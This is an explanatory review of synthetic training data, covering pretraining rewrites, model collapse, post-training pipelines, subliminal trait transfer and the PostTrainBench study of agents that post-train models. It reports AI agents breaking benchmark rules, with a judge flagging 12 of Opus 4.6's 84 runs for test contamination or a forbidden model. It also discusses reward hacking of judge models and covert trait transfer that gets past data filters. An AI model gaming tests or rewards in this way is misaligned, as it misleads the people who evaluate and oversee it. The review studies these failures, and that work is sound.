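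Large generators are mostly not worth the extra money for producing pretraining text. In *BeyondWeb*, students (the models trained on the generated text) scored 47.3% with a generator of 1 billion parameters, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion. Niklaus and colleagues found no improvement beyond about 1 billion, even when they trained a student with 6.2 billion parameters. The exception was an elaborate prompt that asked the generator to plan before rewriting, which a generator with 4 billion parameters handled better than one with 1 billion. A generator's own benchmark scores also don't predict the quality of its training text. The four models that *BeyondWeb* compared differed by 7 points on general benchmarks, and the weakest produced the best training text.

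### How much of the mixture should be synthetic

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than a thousand models at Meta, with up to 3 billion parameters and on up to 200 billion tokens. A separate model with 7 billion parameters generated the synthetic data by rewriting web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, and by writing textbook chapters from keywords. The researchers mixed each kind with ordinary web text in several proportions. They then measured how well the trained models predicted text from a range of other sources, so that the results wouldn't depend on benchmark formats.

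Training only on rephrased text was no better than training only on web text, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse. But at larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks never did.

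Such large multiples come partly from the shape of the curve. Kang and colleagues describe the loss of a model of fixed size after D tokens as

loss = B / D^β + E

E is the floor that more data can't get the loss below, and B and β describe how quickly the loss approaches it. The curve flattens as D grows, so even a modest improvement in loss takes much more data. If β were 0.3, a mixture that lowered B by 10% would reach the same loss with 30% fewer tokens, and one that halved B would need a tenth as many. Kang and colleagues also estimate that nearly all the mixtures with synthetic text have a lower floor than web text alone. In that case, the factor by which they reduce the tokens needed grows as the target loss approaches the floor for web text.

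The web text in this comparison was also unfiltered. A developer who already selects pages carefully should expect a smaller gain.

Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text settles at about 30%. Their finest-grained comparison had no mixture between 20% and 50%, so the figure is rough. Niklaus and colleagues found gains at every share from 10% to 90%, with the best results between 60% and 80%. They scored their models on benchmarks, which resemble the synthetic formats, and this probably explains much of the disagreement. Both found that models need some human text. When Niklaus and colleagues trained on tutorials alone, the score fell from 14.30 to 12.32, mainly because the models got worse at everyday language.

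How much synthetic text to use may also depend on the size of the model. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated their curves to larger models, a high share looked less attractive. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, so a team building one a hundred times that size would have to run its own tests.

### Less computing is not less work

In *BeyondWeb*, DatologyAI trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 60% web text and 40% its own synthetic text. After 23.2 billion tokens, it matched a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. That is a speed-up of 7.7×. Against Nemotron-Synth, an existing synthetic dataset, the speed-up was 2.7×. The second figure is more informative, because part of the first comes from DatologyAI's choice to rewrite selected pages from a better collection than RedPajama. DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in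 the result.

These speed-ups are measured in training tokens. If a mixture reached the same quality with half the tokens, Olmo 3's 44.5 days of pretraining would shrink to about 22. A team could instead train for the full 44.5 days and get a better model. Either way, someone has to produce the text first, which takes computing and work.

The computing is easy to estimate. A network with N parameters needs about 2N operations to read or write a token, the approximation used in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025). Training takes about 6N per token, because the software must also work out how to change each parameter. For a trillion tokens, a generator with 1 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion, this gives

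generation: 2 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²¹ operations

training: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations

Generating the text adds about 5% to the compute needed for training, or about 10% if the generator also processes a source text as long as its output. This percentage grows in proportion to the generator's size. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, producing the text would take more than three times as many operations as training on it, and processing the sources would double the generator's operations.

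Generation compares less favourably with training when measured in GPU time. Niklaus and colleagues used their best recipe and a generator with 1.7 billion parameters to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens. By the formula, writing it should take 8% of the computation needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text, or 16% if reading the input is included. The generation took about 14,700 hours on H100 GPUs. Training would take roughly as long, about 14,000 hours, if it ran at 40% of the GPUs' peak speed. A generator has to finish each token before it can start the next, and the GPU spends most of that time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. However, teams can use one dataset to train many models. Generation also used to take much more GPU time. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, took about 352,000 GPU-hours with a 70-billion-parameter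 generator.

Finding the recipe took more compute than using it. Hugging Face, where most of this work took place, reports that the search took 90 experiments and 12.7 GPU-years. That is about 4,600 GPU-days, compared with 612 for generating FinePhrase. On 100 GPUs, the search would take six and a half weeks and the generation six days. People also had to design the prompts, read samples and work out why some generators did better than others. DatologyAI calls generation at this scale a formidable engineering challenge, and rebuilt its system because the first version was rigid and slow to experiment with.

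Generating synthetic pretraining text is mostly extra work for developers, done to save computing or to get a better model. It doesn't replace hours that people used to spend writing, because no team would have tried to write this much by hand. At 1,000 words an hour, FinePhrase would take one full-time writer about 180,000 years. Developers do save time if they download a finished dataset or copy a published recipe. Agents might also take over part of the search for better recipes, since each recipe is scored, but each trial means training a model on 21 billion tokens with 64 GPUs. Trying hundreds of ideas would therefore take much more computing than it did in autoresearch, where a trial took five minutes.

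### Model collapse

If models learn from text that earlier models wrote, small errors could build up over generations until their output becomes uniform or meaningless. Researchers call this model collapse.

Take a bell curve with a variance (a measure of its width) of 1, and draw 100 random samples from it. Fit a new bell curve to the samples, throw the old one away, draw 100 samples from the new curve, and repeat. The fit measures the spread of the samples around their own average, and they lie closer to that than to the true centre of the curve. The new curve is therefore slightly too narrow on average. With n samples per generation, the expected variance after k generations is

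expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k

With n = 100, the average variance falls by 1% each generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value. Most runs end up lower, typically around 13%, because a few that stay wide pull up the average.

Language has many rare words, facts and turns of phrase, and these disappear first. If a fact appears on average once in each generation's text, there is a 37% chance that it will be missing from the next generation's text, and a model trained only on that text can't learn it.

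*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem famous. It demonstrated the problem in OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, using a loop where each generation's output replaced the previous generation's data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists the three sources of error that the 2024 paper identified: the number of samples is limited, as with the bell curve; the network may be unable to represent the true distribution; and training may not find the best fit even if one exists.

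Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it instead of replacing the old data. In linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error then stayed below a fixed limit however many generations followed. The newest data makes up half the total in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on, so its random errors shift the fit by less each time. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. When new data replaces the old, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit.

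Both results are more than two years old, and later work has mostly examined when each applies. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that even full replacement need not destroy the bell curve if the number of samples grows fast enough. For example, if generation i draws 100 × i² samples, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of its original value. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) says that keeping the old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that doing so only delays collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that a mismatch between the target and the synthetic data speeds up collapse. This is a reason to be wary of strict quality filters, which may remove unusual text along with the bad.

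Some of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. Kang and colleagues trace a similar claim, that 1% is enough, to an experiment with a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They saw no such effect in their own, much larger experiments with rephrased text. Their textbook mixtures did show some of the predicted damage, which fits the idea that a model produces repetitive text when it has no source page to work from.

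*Position* (2025), which argues that model collapse is widely misunderstood, calculates how long total collapse takes for a model that chooses among N possible outcomes and learns only from D samples of its own output. If all outcomes start out equally likely, the number of generations until only one is left is proportional to D × log N. With billions of samples, that means billions of generations, so the paper concludes that total collapse is practically no threat now. But real text is not a set of independent draws, and rare facts disappear long before everything else does.

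Pretraining today is very different from Shumailov's loop. The generator usually rewrites pages that people wrote, developers add more human text to the mixture, and the student doesn't normally become the next generator. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its teachers learned from stable sources. However, Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training. Newer web crawls also contain more and more text from models, so developers who want to be sure of a stable source have good reason to keep their old crawls.

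## Generating examples, preferences and tasks for post-training

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and each example directly shapes how the model behaves, so developers check the data much more carefully. Models now write worked answers for the student model to imitate, judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better (preference labels), and create tasks with automatic checks for the student to practise on during RL.

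### The pipeline

Suppose a team wants its model to get better at competition maths. It might work as follows:

1. The team collects seed prompts, here a few thousand problems, and has a model write variations on them. If it has no problems to start from, it can make them from documents. The pipeline in *IQuest-Q1* (2026) expands a list of concepts into narrow scientific topics, finds and filters documents on each, and turns them into questions with reference answers.
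2. A teacher model writes several answers to each problem, since some attempts will fail.
3. A verifier compares each final answer with the known one. If the prompt has no checkable answer, such as a request for a poem, a judge model grades the attempts instead.
4. Software removes near-duplicates and any problem that also appears in the benchmarks, to prevent contamination.
5. The team trains the student on the remaining answers.
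6. It also trains a second copy for equally long without the new data, and compares the two. If the second copy got less training, the comparison would confuse the effect of the data with the effect of training longer.

The method goes back to two projects from 2022. In Self-Instruct, researchers gave a language model a small set of human-written instructions, and the model wrote many more, with answers to train on. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) counts Self-Instruct among the early works that used a strong model's output to train smaller ones. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers using a list of written principles. A model, instead of human raters, then picked the less harmful of two answers. Current pipelines follow the same outline, but they often generate a whole working environment with tools and tests instead of a line of text, as Self-Instruct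 did.

### Why filtering works badly on hard problems

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If a share p of the teacher's answers is right, the share of right answers among those the verifier accepts is

share right = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

The table applies this to 1,000 answers.

| Right answers among 1,000 | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share right after filtering |
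|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | about 83% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | about 28% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 50 | about 4% |

The same verifier that produces a mostly correct dataset from easy problems produces a mostly wrong one from hard problems. Generating more answers doesn't help, because the number of wrong answers grows in proportion to the number of right ones. Developers want data on the hard problems, though, because they gain little from those the model can already solve.

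When only 2% of answers are right, the team would need a verifier that accepts about 0.4% of wrong answers, instead of 5%, for 83% of the accepted answers to be right again. It could also require every answer to pass two checks. If the checks' errors were independent, about 88% of the accepted answers would be right. But different checks often make the same errors. If neither of two test suites includes an empty list as input, a program that crashes only on empty lists will pass both.

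A low acceptance rate can be a warning that many of the accepted answers are wrong. This verifier accepts 6.8% of all answers when 2% are right, and 5% when none are. A team that knows how often its verifier accepts wrong answers should distrust any problem whose acceptance rate is barely above that. Alternatively, it can use a stronger teacher or give hints that make right answers more common.

### Worked answers

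Training a student model on a teacher model's output is called distillation. In the best-known example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples for two to three passes (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, reports that about 600,000 of the samples covered reasoning and 200,000 covered writing, role-playing and other general tasks. DeepSeek built the set by rejection sampling, generating many answers and keeping only those that passed its checks.

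According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the distilled models with 32 and 70 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the distilled models also outperformed DeepSeek's attempts to run large-scale RL directly on a 32-billion-parameter model. A likely reason is that a small model rarely finds a good solution to a hard problem by itself, so RL has few successes to reinforce, whereas the teacher's answers contain complete solutions from the start.

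DeepSeek later used distillation inside a single project. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it first used RL to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and search, all from the same base checkpoint. These specialists then wrote the training data for the final model, whereas the K2 Team averaged its specialists' parameters. DeepSeek found that models trained on the distilled data scored only slightly below the specialists, and that further RL effectively closed the gap.

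### Preference labels

For preference tuning, the Olmo team trains directly on the labelled pairs. Other teams use a judge model's verdicts as the score in RL. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the Kimi Team had Kimi K2 compare pairs of its own answers. DeepSeek gave its judge a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. For a letter of condolence, a rubric might require that the letter name the person who died, offer specific help and stay under 200 words. Criteria like these are easier to grade consistently than overall quality.

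Judge models make systematic mistakes, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. A simple remedy is to run the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and drop the pair if the verdicts conflict. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent. Both verdicts are then right for 64% of pairs and both wrong for 4%, so about 94% of the remaining labels are right, but 32% of the pairs are lost. The real gain is smaller because some biases, such as a preference for long answers, affect both verdicts in the same way.

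Using judge models in RL also makes reward hacking possible. DeepSeek had seen this with neural reward models, which are networks that learn to score answers, often from preference labels. It therefore used none for its first large reasoning runs, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. A verifier could score maths answers instead, but there is no such check for a letter of condolence, so developers have to accept a score that a model can learn to game.

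### Tasks with automatic checks

An RL task needs a problem, an environment and a way to score the result. Public software projects supply much of this for coding tasks. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes a dataset of 50,000 tasks from 128 GitHub repositories. Its software alters functions and classes in working code so that existing tests fail, and the model has to fix the code. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with this data solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports.

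Models may learn less from artificial bugs than from real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) trained models in the same way on the synthetic SWE-smith dataset and the much smaller SWE-Gym, and those trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse. The paper concludes that realistic data matters more than volume. It also presents its own dataset, built from real projects, which raised a model's score on the same benchmark from 22.0% to 64.0%. That comparison is with the model before it was trained on the dataset, so it doesn't show how much of the gain other data would have produced.

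DeepSeek used real bugs too. It collected millions of bug reports, each paired with the code change that fixed it, and filtered the pairs with rules and a judge model. An agent then installed each project and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed before. This left tens of thousands of environments in eight or more programming languages. These were all the agent tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2*:

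| Type of task | Number | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| Problems to solve by running code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

Only about 5% of the tasks had a generated environment, which an agent built. For a category such as travel planning, the agent gathers data on cities, hotels and restaurants into a database, then writes functions to query it. It proposes a simple task and two programs, one that solves the task using only those functions and one that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises the programs. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process. One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotels or restaurants, and a food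 budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. A few lines of code can check a plan for this trip, though searching all the possible plans is hard.

DeepSeek next ran RL on these tasks and kept only those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removes impossible tasks if the checking programs are nearly perfect. If a checker wrongly accepted 5% of attempts at random, an impossible task would still have a 99.4% chance of being kept. The filter for search questions has a similar problem. To select hard questions, DeepSeek kept only those that several answering agents all got wrong, but good agents will also all disagree with a wrong reference answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong references, and the agents all fail on 10% of the other 950. The filter keeps 95 good questions and all 50 bad ones. DeepSeek therefore also had another agent, with access to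 a search engine, verify the reference answers.

A task's difficulty affects how much a model can learn from it through RL. In DeepSeek's method, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt's score counts relative to the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts per task, this happens about 36% of the time on a task the model solves in 12% of attempts, and about 85% of the time on one it solves in 2%. The Kimi Team selected problems of moderate difficulty for the same reason.

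On a sample of 50 of the general tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded in 12% of first attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 62%. With four attempts at each task, the DeepSeek model still solved only 26%. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 40%, so it must have had almost no chance on many of them.

DeepSeek also tested whether training on the generated tasks carries over to other tool use. It trained a post-SFT checkpoint with RL on the generated general tasks alone, and performance rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks that were not part of the training. RL on search and code alone did not improve performance on them. This is better evidence than a finished model's score because little else differed, although DeepSeek was testing its own method.

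Building a working copy of every tool is laborious, so some teams use a language model to simulate the tools. For Kimi K2, the Kimi Team collected more than 3,000 real tool descriptions and generated over 20,000 more, for fields such as financial trading and robot control. The team then generated thousands of agents with different tools, and tasks with rubrics for each. One model acted as the user, while a simulator returned the tools' results, tracked the effects of earlier actions and, by design, included some failures. A judge kept only the attempts that met the rubric, which left tens of thousands of examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For coding, the team used real execution environments.

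Simulated tools can contradict themselves, as when a simulated calendar shows a meeting that the agent has just deleted. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* warns that such simulators are unsuitable for direct use in RL because the same action in the same state can produce different responses. A judge may catch a contradictory example in an SFT dataset, but in RL the contradiction can repeatedly reward the wrong behaviour.

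By 2026 DeepSeek was training the task-writing itself. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes RL in which the model builds tasks and earns rewards for making them difficult and correct. Several agents share the work on each coding task:

- A first agent checks that the project can run and that tests can judge the result, picks a starting point in its history and designs the task.
- Another builds the environment and removes any traces of the solution.
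- Several more attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts, looking for errors, unfair tests and ways to cheat.
- A repair agent fixes whatever the inspector found, and the task goes through verification again.

DeepSeek re-examines tasks whenever it reuses them, since new attempts may expose a fault that the first inspection missed. It used no new training algorithms for this model, and attributes essentially all of the gains from post-training to the scale, variety and checkability of its data and environments. That is a strong claim from a company describing its own pipeline, but the experiment with generated tasks in its earlier report is consistent with it. *QUEST* (2026) adds some support from outside the company. It describes research agents trained only on synthetic tasks, and the largest agent scored best overall among recent open-weight agents on eight benchmarks.

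### Comparison with human labelling

Few developers have measured how much human time this saves. *SWE-smith* claims to produce tasks "at a fraction of prior costs", which refers to money, not hours. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes its data pipeline as fully automatic, without "costly human annotation", but that description doesn't measure cost or time. A proper comparison would have people and models each build a dataset for the same purpose, record the hours, and train identical student models on both, since data that takes less time to build may save nothing if it produces a worse model.

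If a person needed an hour to write a coding task, SWE-smith's 50,000 tasks would take roughly 25 years of full-time work. At 15 minutes each, DeepSeek's 800,000 worked answers would take about 100 years. Without language models, developers would probably have built smaller datasets, so these figures overstate the time saved, as they do for synthetic pretraining text.

People still supply much of the starting material. The pipeline in *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering work, starts from semiconductor work scenarios that experts have reviewed. DeepSeek collects working sessions from employees and outside partners, and employees' reports of the model's failures, then rebuilds those situations as training tasks. For Kimi K2, people wrote the first safety prompts, and experts wrote some of the complicated instructions and their rubrics. Computing replaces some of the remaining labour.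 DeepSeek's latest training needed millions of isolated environments running at once.

### Subliminal learning

A filter can only remove what it can detect. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a teacher can pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection with it, and named this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples per dataset:

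1. A system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before each request, tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher receives a few three-digit numbers and continues the list.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything besides numbers in the right format.
4. A student from the same base model trains on the remaining lists, without the teacher's system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

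The student often answers "cat". Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A stricter filter wouldn't have prevented it, because the preference shows up only as a slight shift in how often the teacher picks certain digits, not in any single number.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes why a shared starting model matters. The system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which biases everything it writes, including the digits. The student can most easily reproduce the biased digits by acquiring the same shift. If its network has the same internal layout, that shift also changes what it says about animals. In a differently organised network, matching the digits would take some other change, unrelated to cats. In a test on two variants of Olmo 3 that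 share a base model, a direction taken from one variant accounted for the other's output on ordinary text nearly as well as the other's own direction did (57.3% against 61.3%). It helped less on number lists, and it didn't help in this way between unrelated model families.

Skills can also be passed on this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in words, then had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions. A copy of the model without the counting training learned from those answers and became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters. In another set-up it gained 32.5 points and reached 59.8%, while a control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, did not improve and scored 26.6%. When the student was Nvidia's Nemotron, which is from a different model family, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised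 Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

Transfer can also occur without a shared base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found it between two Pythia models of different sizes, which can't have started from the same parameters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent when the models share a base, but can also occur between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of topics. In one such experiment, known as phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary instructions. A judge model that had been told about the preference removed every answer in which it found a hint, yet students from other families still acquired the preference. Later analysis found subtle traces in the text that careful readers and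 judge models can often identify. Cross-family transfer may therefore be partly a failure of filtering that better filters could reduce, unlike transfer through number lists, which contain nothing for a filter to find.

The effect is unreliable. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the version with a system prompt produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1. They also found that the effect depends heavily on using the same system prompt to train and test the student. One student chose "wolf" 50.4% of the time under the system prompt from its training, but 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

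Nief and colleagues further argued that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the network's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect vanished in their experiments when they trained the whole network. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. With 25,800 number lists, their fully trained student named cats only 3% of the time, while one with the smallest add-on did so 87% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly, which makes the result more relevant to real projects, since they use large datasets. Repeating a small dataset many times didn't have the same effect as adding new examples. Both groups still tested simple preferences, and Feng and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing,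 so their results don't contradict the effect's dependence on context.

Labels can also carry traits. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, which uses existing preference pairs and generates no new text. A model scores each pair by how much a system prompt about loving owls would increase its leaning towards the preferred answer. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can make a student model favour owls. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait transferred through a judge's scores alone, while the student trained only on text it had written itself. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed the difference in scores between judges with and without the trait.

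The simplest precaution is to use a teacher or judge from a different model family, but developers commonly use the same one. DeepSeek's specialists came from the same base checkpoint as the model they taught, and Kimi K2 judged its own answers. Developers who do this can't rely on inspecting the data, especially since Feng and colleagues found that the same dataset may transfer almost nothing under one training set-up and a great deal under another. They have to test the trained student on subjects the data never mentioned. Direct questions can also miss a trait. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests.

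## Running post-training from start to finish

Besides making the data, post-training involves picking a method, writing the training script, noticing when a run fails, testing the result and deciding what to change. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can do all of this alone.

Each task gives the agent a small base model, a target benchmark, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours. The agent gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings, and it can't ask anyone for help. The four base models have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (two sizes of Qwen3, plus SmolLM3 and Gemma 3). Each is paired with each of seven benchmarks, which makes 28 tasks, and the agent trains a separate model for each task.

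The agent may not train on the test questions, change the evaluation program, or submit any model other than the one it received and trained. It may run the evaluation program as often as it likes, which it needs to do to check its progress. But it then chooses its final version using the same questions that decide its score. As with the speedrun timings, the best of several results is partly luck, so the final score looks slightly too good.

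### The scoring

Rank and colleagues average an agent's results on each benchmark over the four base models, then combine the seven averages. The weight of each benchmark is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

The official score is the score of the version that the model's developer post-trained and released. The official versions score 27.5 points higher than the base models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 83.5 points higher on function calling, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on function calling.

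With these weights, the total shows how much of the gap between base and official models the agent closes on an average benchmark. The base models have a total of 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original paper, reached 23.2%, so it closed (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36%, of the gap. The share varies widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Opus 4.6's models | Official versions | Gap closed |
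|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
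| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |

The weighting makes the total sensitive to luck on AIME, which has only 30 questions. One more right answer from one of the four models adds about 0.2 points to the total.

After each run, a judge model checks the agent's code for test questions in the training data or the use of a forbidden model. A run that breaks either rule gets the score of the untrained base model. The *PostTrainBench* website shows the same score for runs that end without a working model. The total therefore depends on both how often an agent delivers a valid model and how good its models are. The judge flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs, including eight of its 12 runs on HumanEval. Its low HumanEval average probably consists largely of base-model scores.

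An agent whose honest attempts have all failed loses nothing by cheating, because the penalty is the base score it would get anyway.

### One run, step by step

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model completes Python functions from short descriptions.

The agent began by writing a seven-item to-do list, checking the timer and the GPU, and testing the base model on 20 questions. The model got none right. The agent then searched the web for a public dataset of coding exercises and wrote a script for SFT with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. To prevent contamination, the script discarded any example that defined any of more than 70 HumanEval functions.

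The agent set the first training run to go through 203,178 examples twice, which would have taken almost 15 hours, more than the whole task allowed. The run hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes, with 38% of its steps finished and an estimated nine hours left. The progress display would have shown within minutes that the run was too long, but the agent evidently didn't act on it.

With 3 hours and 57 minutes left, the agent reduced the data to 20,000 examples, doubled the batch size and trained for a single pass. This run finished, but the evaluation program couldn't load the trained model. Gemma 3 also handles images, and the program needed a settings file for image processing that was missing from the trained model's folder. The agent worked this out from the error message, downloaded the file from the original model and measured a score of 28.7% on 150 questions. A last run, with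 two passes over 30,000 examples, raised the score to 37.3%.

The task took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude API fees. Renting the GPU at the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume would add $23 to $28. At these prices, the wasted run matters mostly because it used up more than half of the time. Timing the first hundred steps would have prevented it.

### What the agents choose

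Every agent used SFT as its main method, although the instructions left the choice open. The only RL method Rank and colleagues found was GRPO, DeepSeek's method of comparing attempts within a group. Only Claude models used it, and always after SFT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Sonnet 4.6 also tried preference tuning once.

It makes sense to start with SFT, which can raise the success rate. The base models solve only 1.7% of AIME questions, so without SFT most groups of attempts would fail completely and the model would learn nothing from them.

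It is less clear whether the agents should have used more RL. Sonnet 4.6 used RL about ten times as often as Opus 4.6 but had a lower total score, 16.4%. Sonnet 4.6 had the best HumanEval average of any agent, 42.4%, but Rank and colleagues ran it only once per task, and other differences between the agents could explain the result.

The agents put most of their effort into data and settings. Many of their folders contain successive versions of a training script, in some cases up to a tenth. Opus 4.6 typically wrote between three and eight per task, sometimes more, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two. The agents also differed in how much of the network they trained. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA almost every time, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro trained the whole network in about two thirds of its tasks.

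Many agents stopped long before the ten-hour limit. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged 53 minutes at its medium reasoning setting and scored 13.8%. At its high setting, which lets it write more reasoning before it acts, it took 1 hour 39 minutes and scored 17.8%. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, agents reached 10% to 12% within an hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. A 20-hour limit didn't help because agents often quit before the tenth hour. The website also lists "reprompted" entries, in which a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early.

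More reasoning can also lower scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% at medium reasoning effort and 17.2% at high, where it produced about twice as much text. Rank and colleagues think it did worse at high because it had to condense its record of the session more often to fit the amount of text it can handle.

The scaffold can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one, which is almost exactly the score of the untrained base models. Opus 4.5, however, scored about 17% in both OpenCode and Claude Code.

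### What the gap to the official models means

Rank and colleagues also raised the base models' total score from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The models that Opus 4.6 trained scored 23.2%, which is 5.1 points higher, but the whole difference comes from function calling. On the other six benchmarks taken together, the base models with examples did slightly better.

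This suggests that the agents mostly taught the models how to present an answer. GPQA offers four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The base models score 8.5% because they often fail to give their answer in the format the evaluation program accepts. Opus 4.6's models score 25.5%, which closes 61% of the gap, but random guessing in the right format would close 60%. Rank and colleagues expect that better formatting and instruction-following could bring an agent's total to around 30%. They think an agent would probably need distillation from stronger models, RL or new methods to get much closer to the official versions.

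The order of the best agents is uncertain. Opus 4.6 scored 23.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 21.6% and GPT-5.2 21.4%, but repeated runs of the same agent typically differ by one to two and a half points. Scores have improved by much more than that over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%.

None of these scores measures a speed-up. The benchmark fixes the time and measures quality, and it has no results from engineers given the same GPU and ten hours. The official versions are a poor substitute for that comparison because, as Rank and colleagues note, developers typically spend thousands of GPU-hours on post-training. An engineer with one GPU and ten hours might not get close to 51.1% either.

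### Why 89% against 67% does not mean equal skill

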